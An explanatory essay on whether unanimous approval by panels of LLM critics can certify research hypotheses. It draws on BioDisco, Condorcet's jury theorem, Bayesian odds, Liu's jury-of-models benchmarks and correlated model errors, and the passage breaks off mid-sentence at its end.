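# Can Unanimous Agreement Among LLM Critics Certify the Accuracy of a Research Hypothesis?

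## How LLM critics screen research hypotheses, and what certification would require

A research hypothesis is a statement about the world that an experiment could show to be false, for example that blocking a certain protein slows a certain tumour. Several research groups now generate hypotheses automatically using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The model reads published papers and databases and proposes links that nobody has reported. Often a model also does the first round of checking, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. *Do LLMs Know a Good Hypothesis When They See One?* (2026) names this practice as the main way of evaluating machine-written hypotheses, alongside manual review by experts. An LLM critic is a model prompted to judge a hypothesis or a research plan. Several critics judging the same hypothesis form a panel, and their approval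 is unanimous when all of them accept it.

Researchers screen hypotheses because testing them takes far more time and money than generating them. BioDisco, an open-source system, generates a biomedical hypothesis in two to three minutes for about seven US cents, according to Ke, George and colleagues (2025), in *BIODISCO*. A laboratory test of the same hypothesis can take months. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, sums up one such project with the remark that "generation is cheap and adjudication is the product". Screening can remove most of the hypotheses. Chang, Ondov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Scientific Trajectories to Predict Future Biomedical Discoveries*, generated 1,465 hypotheses about CAR-T therapy, a cancer treatment that uses engineered immune cells. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored them for novelty from 0 to 5. Two cell biologists then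 reviewed the 240 that scored 4 or 5 and judged 37 to be both new and biologically plausible. The biologists never saw the other 1,225, so nobody knows how many good ideas were lost in the scoring. In *Hakken* (2026), experts picked three hypotheses for laboratory testing from almost 3,000 that had passed automatic filtering.

### One hypothesis in BioDisco

In a worked example from Ke and colleagues, the user types "Role of GPR153 in vascular injury and disease". GPR153 is a receptor protein found on cells of the blood vessel wall, among others. One LLM agent (a model with its own instructions and tools) searches the medical literature and writes a summary. Another retrieves the entries connected to GPR153 from a knowledge graph, a database of genes, proteins, drugs and diseases and their links. A third acts as a biomedical researcher and writes up to three hypotheses. One hypothesis was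 that active GPR153 in the muscle cells of the vessel wall increases the activity of inflammatory genes through the YAP/TAZ signalling pathway, and so promotes neointima, the thickening of the inner wall after an injury.

The critic comes next. It receives the hypothesis, the background summary and the retrieved papers, and gives four scores from 0 to 5, each with a one-sentence reason:

- **Novelty:** does the hypothesis contain ideas that the background lacks?
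- **Relevance:** how well does it fit the background and the evidence?
- **Significance:** how far could it advance biology or medicine?
- **Verifiability:** can current methods test it reliably?

The prompt tells the model to be conservative and to give a 5 only when it has no reservations. The GPR153 hypothesis received scores of 4, 5, 4 and 4, for a total of 17 out of 20.

A reviewer agent then chooses what to improve. It targets any score of 3 or below or, if there is none, a 4, in a fixed order that puts novelty first and verifiability last. Here it chose novelty, asked for more mechanistic detail and queried the knowledge graph again. A refiner agent used the new material to add three proteins to the hypothesis, and the total score rose to 19. Later rewrites added two more proteins but left the total at 19. Verifiability stayed at 4 throughout because the critic judged that the growing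 network would be hard to test. The loop runs for up to three cycles. After each one, a decision module compares the total with a preset threshold, accepts strong hypotheses early and discards those that keep scoring badly. The user receives the highest-scoring hypotheses.

Shao, Kwon and colleagues (2025), in *Orphan receptor GPR153 facilitates vascular damage responses*, had already found that suppressing GPR153 in human vessel muscle cells lowered YAP and TAZ levels and the activity of NF-κB, a master switch for inflammation. Mice that lacked the receptor in those cells grew less neointima after an artery was tied off. The first version of the hypothesis was very close to these results, and BioDisco's own search had found the paper, yet the critic gave it a 4 for novelty and cited the link to YAP/TAZ as a reason. The score rose as the rewrites moved away from what the mouse experiments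 supported and towards a longer chain of named proteins, where each added link could be wrong. This is a single case, and Ke and colleagues did no laboratory work, so the final version may yet turn out to be true. But a score of 19 out of 20 does not mean a 95% chance of being right. Ke and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics capture whether hypotheses *seem* novel or significant, and they warn of Goodhart's law, by which a measure stops being a good one once a system optimises for it.

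### Scores, rankings and votes

BioDisco's loop has only one critic. What unanimity means on a panel depends on the form of the verdict.

When critics give rubric scores, as in BioDisco, unanimous approval means that every critic scored the hypothesis at or above a chosen cut-off. Many panels take an average instead. In *FIG-MAC* (2026), a technical, a practical and an ethical reviewer each score five qualities, and the system gives more weight to the more confident reviewers, so a high score from one can make up for a low score from another. A unanimity rule prevents this, but its results depend heavily on the cut-off and on how the models use the scale. In *HypoKG*, Okonkwo, Okunoye and Arpinar (2026) had two LLM judges score 13,200 hypotheses on a scale from 5 to 25. The judges' scores correlated fairly well (r = 0.776) but differed by 2.1 points on average, enough to split the judges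 on a hypothesis near the cut-off. Scores also bunch together. When Ke and colleagues had a model rate the relevance of hypotheses from five versions of their system on a scale from 0 to 3, every version averaged 2.99 or 3.00. Critics that score this way would agree unanimously on nearly everything. *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (2026) found bunching in the middle of the scale instead, with LLM judges often giving near-identical, mediocre ratings for novelty.

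Pairwise ranking avoids the cut-off. The critic sees two hypotheses and picks the better one, and a statistical model turns many such picks into a ranking. Some systems use Elo ratings, borrowed from chess. Ke and colleagues used the Bradley–Terry model to compare versions of BioDisco:

$$\log \text{odds}(i \text{ beats } j) = \alpha + \beta_i - \beta_j$$

Here β is the strength of each contestant and α is the advantage of being shown first. For novelty they estimated α at 0.80, so if two contestants are equally good, the one shown first wins about 69% of the time. Unanimity in a ranking means that every critic prefers the same candidate. Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) report in *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* that four different LLM judges all preferred the output of Co-Scientist, Google's hypothesis system, to that of three other models. But a ranking always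 has a winner, even if every candidate is false. Gottweis and colleagues checked their Elo ratings against a set of hard science questions with known answers. Higher-rated answers were right more often, which counts in favour of the method, but the top-rated answer was still wrong on more than one question in five.

The simplest form of screening is an accept/reject vote, where unanimity has a plain meaning. *JuryProbe* (2026), a study of models that check factual claims, defines a false consensus as one in which all judges accept the same corrupted claim. A system that calls in a human only when the judges disagree will never catch this failure. A unanimity rule gives each critic a veto, which can block good hypotheses as well as bad ones. *Vibe Coding on Trial* (2026) tested every possible committee drawn from six models on 492 database queries and found that larger unanimous committees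 accepted fewer bad queries but also fewer good ones. If five critics each accept 90% of true hypotheses, and their mistakes are independent, all five will accept 59% of the true ones. A softer veto, which takes several votes to reject, may work better. In *Beyond Consensus* (2025), where 14 models judged whether other models' outputs were valid, the largest error was 14.8% under majority vote and 2.8% when any four "invalid" votes were enough to reject.

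### Four different questions

A hypothesis can be new, cite its sources correctly, and come with a workable experiment, yet still be false. A critic's approval therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these properties the critic assessed.

*BioInsight* (2026) scores whether the biological statements in a report are factually correct and properly qualified. HypoKG similarly scores whether the strength of a claim matches the evidence the model had. Okonkwo and colleagues found that this score can be lower when the total score is higher. Models that had only the enzyme and the disease, and not the biochemical path between them, wrote the hypotheses with the highest total scores (16.7 out of 25, compared with about 15 with the full path), but those hypotheses were less well grounded.

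An LLM critic judges the novelty of an idea poorly without access to the literature. Gottweis and colleagues had their reviewing agent rate the novelty of ideas that were already in print. Its average rating was 6.14 out of 10 without web search and 2.38 with it. *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment* (2026) reports that LLM judges rated machine-written research questions as highly novel where domain experts sharply disagreed.

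A study plan is sound if it could properly test the hypothesis, whatever the result. Scores for feasibility, testability or verifiability partly cover soundness, though BioDisco's verifiability score measures whether some test exists, not whether a particular plan would work.

BioDisco's critic has no score for accuracy, meaning whether the hypothesis is true, and neither do most of the other rubrics here. *EvoScientist* (2026) runs a tournament on four qualities, none of which is truth. Among the ranking systems, *DeepInnovator* (2026) comes closest to judging accuracy, because its judge picks the hypothesis more likely to produce a successful experimental result.

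| System | What the critics judge | Truth? |
|---|---|---|
| BioDisco, by Ke and colleagues | novelty, relevance, significance, verifiability | no |
| *FIG-MAC* | novelty, significance, effectiveness, clarity, feasibility | no |
| *EvoScientist* | novelty, feasibility, relevance, clarity | no |
| HypoKG, by Okonkwo and colleagues | relevance, mechanism, testability, novelty, fit of claim to evidence | no |
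| *DeepInnovator* | five qualities, among them likely experimental success | close, but only relative to a rival |
| Co-Scientist, by Gottweis and colleagues | correctness, quality, novelty, safety | yes |

Co-Scientist is the exception. Its reviewing agent scores correctness, and in one mode it breaks a hypothesis into its assumptions and checks each separately. Gottweis and colleagues measured how well the correctness reviews work using the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On their own dataset, the reviews reached 0.521, and 0.597 once another agent fed back lessons from earlier reviews. A score labeled "correctness" is therefore not necessarily a good measure of correctness, though these figures come from Gemini 2.0 models, which are now several generations old, and current models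 may well do better.

In *LLM4SR*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 21 hypothesis-generation methods and found that 13 include some check of validity. They write that real feedback on validity should come from experiments, but experiments are slow and expensive, so nearly all of these systems rely on a model's judgment instead. They list four exceptions, which run code, compare the hypothesis with data or use a physics simulation.

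### What it would take to certify a panel

Certifying hypotheses here means justifying an upper limit on the share of approved hypotheses that are wrong, such as "at most 5% of the hypotheses this panel approves unanimously are false". The limit applies to the approved hypotheses as a group. Each hypothesis is either true or false, and the most a reader can learn about it from the certificate is the error rate of its group.

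That error rate depends on more than the quality of the critics. Let π be the share of candidates that were true to begin with (the base rate), *t* the share of true candidates that the panel approves, and *f* its false-acceptance rate, the share of false candidates that it approves. Then:

$$\text{share of approved hypotheses that are wrong} = \frac{(1-\pi)f}{(1-\pi)f + \pi t}$$

The share of approved hypotheses that are false depends on the panel's accuracy and on the base rate, which is the share of candidates that are true. For example, a panel might review 1,000 candidates and approve 80% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. If 500 candidates are true, it approves 400 true and 50 false hypotheses, so 11% of the approved set is false. If 100 are true, it approves 80 true and 90 false ones, and 53% of the set is false. If only 10 are true, 93% of the set is false. At a base rate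 of one in ten, the panel would have to cut its false-acceptance rate from 10% to about 0.5%, while still approving 80% of true hypotheses, for only 5% of the approved set to be false. Nobody knows the base rate for machine-written hypotheses in general, but it is probably low for a system that produces bold ideas in bulk.

Adding critics helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. *CalibratedRubric* (2026), which is about choosing criteria for evaluating LLMs, gives a formula that also applies here. The odds that a hypothesis is true are the odds implied by the base rate, multiplied for each critic that accepts it by the ratio of that critic's true-acceptance rate to its false-acceptance rate. Suppose three critics each accept 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones, a ratio of 3. If one in ten hypotheses is true, the odds after unanimous approval are 1/9 × 3 × 3 × 3, or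 three to one in favour of the hypothesis. This multiplication is valid only if the critics err independently. If all three make identical mistakes, the second and third votes add no information, and the odds are 1/9 × 3, or three to one against the hypothesis.

Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, show what a certificate looks like in practice, for a system that answers medical exam questions. The user names a tolerable error rate α, and the procedure guarantees

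$$\Pr[\text{error rate among released answers} \le \alpha] \ge 1-\delta$$

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails because of an unlucky calibration sample. That sample is a set of questions with known ground truth, the reference answers that verdicts are checked against. The procedure counts the errors among the sample questions it would have answered and uses the binomial distribution to ask how likely so few errors would be if the true rate were above α. For a 5% limit at 95% confidence, the same test on a single fixed panel needs at least 59 approved hypotheses with known answers, all of them correct. Hakken sent three to the laboratory.

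The guarantee also requires that the calibration questions and the later ones come from the same distribution, because the error rate among unanimous answers can vary widely between question sets. Wang and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from a small open model. On one exam set, all eight agreed at once on 746 questions, and 100 of those unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong. On a set of expert-level questions, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong. Larger models would make fewer mistakes, but an error limit measured on familiar questions would still be a poor guide to harder ones, and new hypotheses are likely to be hard.

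Unlike an exam question, an untested hypothesis has no answer key, and its absence from the literature does not make it false. Chang and colleagues checked whether pairs of biological entities in their generated hypotheses appeared together in later papers. Even in the best settings, only about 2% were new pairs that did, and they caution against treating the rest as refuted, since few plausible ideas get tested within a few years. One of their CAR-T hypotheses, about a treatment for synovial sarcoma, drew only on literature up to March 2023, and supporting experiments in mice appeared in June 2026. Anyone grading it in 2025 would have found no evidence either way. Researchers can avoid this problem by hiding known results from a system and asking it to predict them, but then they choose which results count. Ke and colleagues tested BioDisco this way on 300 pairs of entities, and it predicted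 the direction of the effect correctly in about 85% of cases. They had left out pairs with no relation, so the test could not show how often BioDisco proposes a link where none exists.

The rest of the debate involves three positions on unanimous approval. The first is that agreement among models is evidence that a hypothesis is correct. The second is that even unanimous agreement cannot replace checking a hypothesis against the facts, because models can share the same mistake. The third is that critics are worth using as a filter, provided that someone has measured the filter's error rate on hypotheses already known to be true or false.

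## The case that agreement among models is evidence of correctness

Competent critics have a common reason to accept a true hypothesis, but they can unanimously accept a false one only if every critic makes a mistake. This becomes less likely with each added critic, provided the critics have no shared reason to go wrong.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

The mathematical version dates from 1785, when the Marquis de Condorcet analysed majority votes on questions with one right answer and one wrong one. His theorem assumes that voters are competent, meaning that each is right with the same probability *p*, which is above one half, and independent, meaning that one voter's being right or wrong gives no information about the others. Under these conditions, the majority's chance of being right rises towards 100% as the group grows. If each voter is right 70% of the time, a majority of three is right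 78% of the time and a majority of nine 90%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) compares the votes to tosses of a coin biased towards the truth, where more tosses show the bias more reliably. If *p* is below one half, the majority becomes less likely to be right as the group grows.

Independence is the harder condition to meet. Voters who never communicate can still make the same mistakes if they have seen the same misleading evidence or learned the same methods. LLM critics can too, even when they never see each other's verdicts, because their developers trained them on much of the same text.

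The standard way to handle shared causes is to hold them fixed and ask whether the votes are independent given those causes. They usually are, but the assumption that voters are competent then becomes harder to defend, because most voters will be wrong in the cases where the shared evidence is misleading. For this reason, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy rejects the claim that very large groups become infallible but keeps the weaker claim that larger groups tend to do better. The weaker claim is enough if agreement among models is meant to be evidence of correctness rather than proof.

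### The odds after a unanimous vote

Condorcet's theorem concerns majorities. A unanimous vote is stronger evidence, and Bayes' rule gives its strength. With π again as the base rate, dividing the share of candidates that are true and win every vote by the share that are false and win every vote gives the odds that a unanimously approved hypothesis is true:

$$\text{odds after approval} = \frac{\pi}{1-\pi} \times \frac{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{true})}{P(\text{all accept} \mid \text{false})}$$

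This formula holds for any panel, however correlated its critics' errors are. If the errors are independent and the *K* critics are equally good, the last fraction simplifies to (*t*₁/*f*₁)^*K*, where *t*₁ and *f*₁ are one critic's acceptance rates for true and false hypotheses.

Take the same critics as in the earlier example, who accept 90% of true hypotheses and 30% of false ones, but let 20% of candidates be true. The starting odds are then 1 to 4, and three approvals raise them to 27 to 4, or about 87%. Nine give almost 5,000 to 1. For 1,000 candidates, 200 of them true:

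| Independent critics, all accepting | True hypotheses approved | False hypotheses approved | Chance that an approved one is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 180 | 240 | 43% |
| 2 | 162 | 72 | 69% |
| 3 | 146 | 22 | 87% |
| 5 | 118 | 2 | 98.4% |
| 9 | 77 | 0.02 | 99.98% |

Using nine critics would eliminate nearly all false approvals but lose more than half of the true hypotheses. A laboratory with far more ideas than it can test might gladly accept that loss.

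This argument also requires less competence from critics than Condorcet's theorem does. A critic's approval is evidence whenever the critic accepts a larger share of true hypotheses than of false ones, even if most of its verdicts are wrong. A lenient critic that accepts 90% of true hypotheses and 80% of false ones would be wrong about two thirds of this pool, but nine independent approvals from such critics would still raise the probability from 20% to 42%. That is a small gain for nine approvals, and real critics can be nearly this lenient. In *Vibe Coding on Trial*, some single judges accepted almost every correct database query but also more than 60% of the wrong ones. Approvals from three such judges, even if fully independent, would raise the probability from 20% to 54% at best.

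When critics are lenient, a single rejection is strong evidence against a hypothesis. In the worked example, a critic rejects 10% of true hypotheses and 70% of false ones, so one rejection divides the odds that the hypothesis is true by seven. The probability that it is true is 87% after three approvals but 24% after two approvals and one rejection, a difference that a majority rule would ignore.

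Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, work out a special case in which true and false are equally likely beforehand and each adviser is right with probability *p*, whichever is the case. With *q* = 1 − *p*, a unanimous panel of *K* advisers is then right with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+(q/p)^K}$$

When three advisers with *p* = 0.7 all agree, they are right 93% of the time. For a given *p*, this probability depends only on the margin between the two sides. If 14 such advisers split 8 to 6, the majority is right 84.5% of the time, the same as a unanimous panel of two.

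Sasahara and colleagues also show how rare unanimity should be on a large independent panel. If twenty advisers are each right 90% of the time, the majority will almost always be correct (above 99.999%), but at least two advisers will stand on each side in 61% of cases. All twenty should agree only about 12% of the time. A large panel that agrees on nearly everything therefore deserves some suspicion. Easy questions or differences in skill may explain the missing dissent, but if neither does, the advisers probably make the same mistakes. The user also can't tell from a unanimous vote whether every adviser is right or every adviser is wrong. Dependence is a concern for LLM panels. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine judges gave only about two independent votes' worth of information.

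### Panels of judges and validators

Much of the current interest in panels goes back to *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024). At the time, most people who used a model to grade other models used GPT-4. Verga's group, at the AI company Cohere, replaced it with three smaller models from different developers: Command R, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5. On one set of factual questions, the panel's agreement with human graders (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was 0.763, compared with 0.627 for GPT-4. The panel's ranking of chatbots was also closer to the public's, and the panel cost seven to eight times less to run. It also reduced favouritism, since GPT-4 as sole judge had ranked another version of GPT-4 second, while the public ranked it fourth.

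These are good results for panels, but they do not show that a panel can recognise the truth. On the factual questions, Verga and colleagues gave each judge the correct answer, so the judge only had to decide whether the response contained it. GPT-4 did badly partly because it brought in outside knowledge, and telling it not to overthink raised its score to 0.725. For a new hypothesis, there is no correct answer to give the judges. Verga and colleagues also left mathematics and reasoning for later work.

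*LLMs as a Jury* (Roche, 2025) describes a system that the publisher Elsevier built on the same idea. Two models rate the output of Elsevier's scientific search tools from 1 to 5 for accuracy, relevance and other qualities. The rating stands if the models agree, and a human expert decides if they don't. Experts also spot-check some of the agreed ratings. An earlier comparison of four models had taken 45 experts four weeks, and the new system cut the experts' workload by more than 80%. This reduction is a strong practical argument for relying on agreement, but Roche doesn't give the error rate for the agreed ratings, which is needed to justify skipping the experts.

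*Probabilistic Consensus through Ensemble Validation* (Naik, 2024) measured how often questions approved unanimously by a panel of models were sound. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote 78 questions in the style of India's civil service examination, and experts checked them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B each answered every question separately, and the system approved a question only if all three chose the same option. About 73% of the original questions were sound, compared with 93.9% of those approved by a unanimous panel of two models and 95.6% of those approved by all three. A two-out-of-three vote reached 86.9%. The unanimous three-model panel approved 45 questions, 2 of them flawed, and rejected 19 sound ones.

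Unanimity helped considerably, though a high share of the questions were sound to begin with. Naik gives the number of sound questions as 57 in one place, but the validation outcomes add up to 62. On either count, three-way agreement multiplied the odds that a question was sound by roughly 5.5 to 8. In a pool where 20% of hypotheses are true, the same multiplier would raise the probability that a unanimously approved hypothesis is true to about 58–66%, far below 95%. The sample is also small, with only two errors, so the true precision could plausibly be anywhere from 85% to 99%. The third model added no statistically significant improvement over the second.

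In *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs*, Mousavi Davoudi, Gholami Davodi and colleagues (2025) take the boldest version of this position, proposing agreement as a way to validate answers when no ground truth exists. Four models took turns writing doctoral-level probability questions for the other three. All three answerers agreed on 74% of the questions written by Gemini 1.5 Flash, but on only 49.5% of those by Llama 3. The majority answer matched the question writer's own in 67% to 88% of cases, depending on the writer. But nobody checked the answers against verified solutions, so the experiment shows how often the models agree but not how often they are right. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues suggest comparing the models with experts as a next step, which would supply the ground truth that the method is meant to do without.

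### Why right answers coincide and wrong ones scatter

Agreement is especially informative when a question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Two people who both get a long multiplication wrong will usually write down different numbers, so if two people write down the same number, it is probably correct.

*Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (Nair-Kanneganti, Chan and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise by sorting answers into three kinds: the correct answer, the most tempting wrong answer, and everything else. Suppose a model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and the most tempting wrong one 10% of the time, and scatters the other 60% over many answers. Any single answer is probably wrong, but if five independent attempts agree, the odds that they agree on the correct answer rather than the tempting wrong one are 0.3⁵ to 0.1⁵, or 243 to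 1. The scattered answers affect only how often all five agree, which here is about once in 400 questions. This is the most favourable case for the position, because a model that is usually wrong becomes highly reliable when its independent answers match.

If a model gives a tempting wrong answer 30% of the time and the correct one 10% of the time, and five independent attempts agree on one of the two, the odds are 243 to 1 that they agree on the wrong one. Further attempts that agree make an error even more likely. Agreement is evidence of correctness only when the model gives the correct answer more often than its most common wrong answer.

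Nair-Kanneganti and colleagues tested increasingly strict voting rules on repeated answers from a single model. When the task was to identify the severity of a leaking heart valve from surgical reports, single answers were right 70% of the time. Requiring more matching answers raised the accuracy of accepted answers to 93%, but left more reports without an answer. On multiplication problems, accuracy rose from 61% to 88%. Because all the answers came from one model, however, an error that was likely in one answer was likely in the others too. Models trained by different companies might be prone to different errors.

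### Liu's jury of models

*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) tested that idea and provides the best evidence so far for trusting agreement. Its panel had four models, each from a different developer: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2.5. The questions came from seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME (an American school competition), MATH-500, OlympiadBench and the grade-school set GSM8K. The other two were GPQA, which covers graduate-level science, and MMLU-Pro, which covers general knowledge with up to ten options per question.

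For each problem, Qwen wrote 12 candidate solutions. Liu then compared several ways of choosing one of the 12, so that a better score could come only from better choosing:

- **Self-consistency** takes the most common answer among Qwen's own 12.
- **A single judge** has one model read each solution and score it from 0 to 10.
- **The jury** has the other three models solve the problem themselves, without seeing the candidates, and picks the candidate whose answer matches the most jurors.
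- **An oracle** picks a correct candidate whenever there is one, which sets the ceiling.

| Benchmark (problems) | Self-consistency | Single judge | Jury | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (30) | 36.7% | 30.0% | 56.7% | 56.7% |
| AIME 2025 (30) | 33.3% | 33.3% | 40.0% | 43.3% |
| MATH-500 (500) | 95.2% | 93.2% | 96.6% | 98.6% |
| OlympiadBench (674) | 65.4% | 62.2% | 72.6% | 79.1% |
| GSM8K (1,319) | 96.7% | 95.9% | 97.2% | 97.9% |
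| GPQA (198) | 33.3% | 26.3% | 35.9% | 53.0% |
| MMLU-Pro (1,000) | 43.8% | 43.9% | 46.2% | 48.9% |

On AIME 2024, the jury found a correct solution whenever the candidates included one. The gain from 36.7% to 56.7% is statistically significant, though its exact size is uncertain because it amounts to six problems out of 30. The jury also gained 20 points when DeepSeek wrote the candidates. On GPQA, the gain was only 2.6 points, or five questions, which could be chance, but with DeepSeek's candidates it was 6.6 points and significant. The jury also did at least as well as four models trained to grade solutions, even though those graders read the full reasoning and the jury compared only final answers.

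Liu attributes the gain to scattered errors and measures how strongly errors coincide, with 1 meaning they are identical. Repeated answers from one model scored 0.68, models of different sizes from the Qwen family 0.52, and models from different families 0.47. Sampling one model more times did not make up the difference. On AIME 2024, 32 attempts by Qwen reached 43.3%, while a direct majority vote over one attempt from each of the four models reached 70.0%.

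Part of that gap arose because some panel members were better at the problems than Qwen. Dropping Qwen or DeepSeek from the panel raised its score to about 77%. Liu therefore also compared mixed panels with single-model panels of equal average accuracy. The mixed panels still scored 12 to 17 points higher on AIME 2024, but they had almost no advantage on AIME 2025 and GPQA. Mixing models clearly helps on some problems, but it is not yet known which ones.

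Agreement was also a sign of correctness for computer programs, where two correct answers can look completely different. Liu counted programs as agreeing if they gave the same outputs on the same inputs. When all four models' programs agreed, they passed separate tests 95.2% of the time, compared with 52.9% when they split.

### What unanimity was worth, and the shared-error floor

For screening hypotheses, the most relevant results are those for the questions on which all four models gave the same answer:

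| Benchmark | Majority answer correct | Questions with a unanimous answer | Unanimous answers correct | Unanimous and wrong, as a share of all questions (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 97.3% | 93.5% | 98.5% | 1.4% (1.0%) |
| MATH-500 | 95.6% | 85.0% | 99.5% | 0.4% (0.6%) |
| OlympiadBench | 73.4% | 53.4% | 92.5% | 4.0% (2.2%) |
| AIME 2024 | 70.0% | 33.3% | 100% | 0% (1.1%) |
| AIME 2025 | 43.3% | 20.0% | 100% | 0% (1.6%) |
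| GPQA | 36.9% | 13.1% | 76.9% | 3.0% (3.0%) |
| MMLU-Pro | 45.8% | 48.0% | 70.2% | 14.3% (15.5%) |

Accuracy was higher for unanimous answers on every benchmark, and twice as high on GPQA. These results strongly suggest that agreement is evidence of correctness, though the strength of that evidence depends heavily on the subject. All 16 unanimous answers on AIME were correct, but a sample that small is compatible with a true error rate as high as 17%.

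Liu calls the last column the shared-error floor, the rate at which the whole panel agrees on one wrong answer, an error that no voting rule can detect. On GPQA the floor is 3% of all 198 questions. Someone deciding whether to trust a unanimous verdict needs the error rate among unanimous answers, which is much higher. The panel was unanimous on only 26 questions, and six of those answers, or 23%, were marked wrong.

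The true figure is probably somewhat better. Liu inspected the six and found that two were correct answers in a different format. The other four were real mistakes, each with a source common to the models. In one, every model gave an energy per mole, as textbooks usually do, but the answer key gave it per gram. In another, all four models made the same modelling assumption about a particle accelerator and got 2,500 revolutions instead of 3,536. The overall GPQA and MMLU-Pro scores are also oddly low for models this strong, so strict answer-matching may have marked other correct answers wrong.

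The predictions in the table come from a formula that Liu calls a parameter-free law. It has three inputs. The average accuracy of the panel's members is *a*, and the correlation between their errors is *ρ*. The third, *s*, is the chance that a model that gets a question wrong gives the same popular wrong answer as the others. Liu assumes that each question has its own difficulty, drawn from a bell-like or U-shaped curve (a beta distribution) whose average is set by *a* and whose spread is set by *ρ*. For a panel of *M* models, the floor is then

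$$\text{floor} = s^M \prod_{j=0}^{M-1} \frac{(1-a)k + j}{k + j}, \qquad k = \frac{1}{\rho} - 1$$

The product is the chance that all the models are wrong, and *s*^*M* is the chance that they then all give the same wrong answer. If four models are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, all four are wrong on 0.8% of questions. With a correlation of 0.5, close to what Liu measured, all four are wrong on 12.3%. If half of the wrong answers go to the popular mistake, the four agree on a wrong answer at least 0.8% of the time, because their mistakes rarely coincide. If nine in ten do, they agree on a wrong answer at least 8% of the time. Scattered wrong answers can therefore offset much of the correlation, but not when only one wrong answer is possible, as in an accept/reject vote, where *s* is 1.

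Across the seven benchmarks, the predicted floors were off by 0.9 percentage points on average, and the predicted accuracies by 2.8 points. The errors were larger on hard problems. For AIME 2025, the law predicted 53% accuracy and the panel reached 43%. Assuming a single popular mistake was also too simple for MMLU-Pro, where the formula gave a floor of 41% instead of 14%. Liu got the figures in the table by measuring how wrong answers were split among up to six popular mistakes.

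"Parameter-free" here means that Liu did not tune the formula to the results. The formula still needs *a*, *ρ* and *s*, and measuring them takes a few hundred questions with known answers. Researchers therefore need some ground truth to work out how far to trust a panel's votes, even though the panel can vote without it.

The source of agreement also matters when using it as a measure of confidence. At equal accuracy on AIME 2024, agreement among different models was better at finding the right answer than agreement among repeated samples of one model, but it was a worse guide to which answers to trust.

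### Jurors who solve and judges who score

Liu distinguishes jurors, who each solve the problem without seeing anyone else's work, from judges, who read an answer and rate it. The panels of Verga and Elsevier consist of judges, while Naik's validators are closer to jurors, since they answer the questions themselves. A judge starts from the answer it is supposed to check, so a persuasive mistake can mislead several judges at once. Separate solvers would each have to make that mistake on their own.

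In Liu's experiment, the single judge was the weakest method overall and usually did worse than a simple vote among the candidates. This does not quite prove that solving problems works better than scoring solutions, because the judge was one model rating its own solutions, while the jury was three other models. The two methods therefore differed in the number and identity of the models as well as in the task. Liu did not test three outside models as judges, and acknowledges that better prompts or a debate between models might narrow the gap.

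Most panels that screen research hypotheses consist of judges, so Liu's results support them only indirectly. A panel would match Liu's setup more closely if it hid the hypothesis and asked each model the underlying question. In the BioDisco example, that would mean asking several models separately how the receptor GPR153 promotes the thickening of injured blood vessels, and seeing whether they name the same pathway. Because there are many possible pathways, unrelated guesses would be unlikely to match. The models could still agree because they had all learned the same paper or textbook assumption, and for a hypothesis that nobody has tested, a shared assumption may be the most likely source of agreement.

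## The case that agreement cannot replace a check against the facts

A unanimous vote looks the same whether the critics are right or wrong. To find out which they are, someone has to check the hypothesis against a source outside the panel, such as an experiment or a proof.

The case against relying on agreement is that language models share mistakes often enough to matter, and that we can't tell how often from the votes. People who trust panels can accept the points above and still disagree, on the grounds that critics seldom make the same mistake together.

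### When a second opinion adds nothing

The problem is older than AI. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked how a layperson should weigh the opinions of specialists, and imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Counting the followers adds nothing to the guru's own opinion, even though each follower is exactly as reliable as the guru. Goldman used Bayes' rule to show why. If experts X and Y both accept a claim, the odds that it is true change by the factor

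$$\frac{P(X \text{ accepts} \mid \text{true})}{P(X \text{ accepts} \mid \text{false})} \times \frac{P(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts, true})}{P(Y \text{ accepts} \mid X \text{ accepts, false})}$$

The left-hand fraction is the weight of X's opinion, and the right-hand fraction is what Y's agreement adds. The right-hand fraction is 1 if Y always copies X, and also if Y agrees with X 80% of the time whether or not the claim is true. In both cases, Y's agreement adds nothing. It is evidence for the claim only if Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right than when X is wrong. That can happen if Y gathers separate evidence, or if Y examines X's reasons and could have found a flaw in them.

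Goldman's argument also covers experts who all repeat the same source, so it can apply to critics that never see each other's verdicts. If an influential review article overstates the link between a protein and a disease, several models trained on it may accept a hypothesis that relies on the overstated link.

### How models come to share mistakes

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes/no forecasting questions. Three different companies built these models, but the correlation between any two models' errors was 0.74 to 0.82. The paper lists overlapping training text, similar fine-tuning on human feedback, and similar architecture as possible explanations. The correlations probably overstate the models' shared flaws, because the error on each question was the forecast probability minus the outcome. An event that nobody could have foreseen therefore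 counts as an error for all three.

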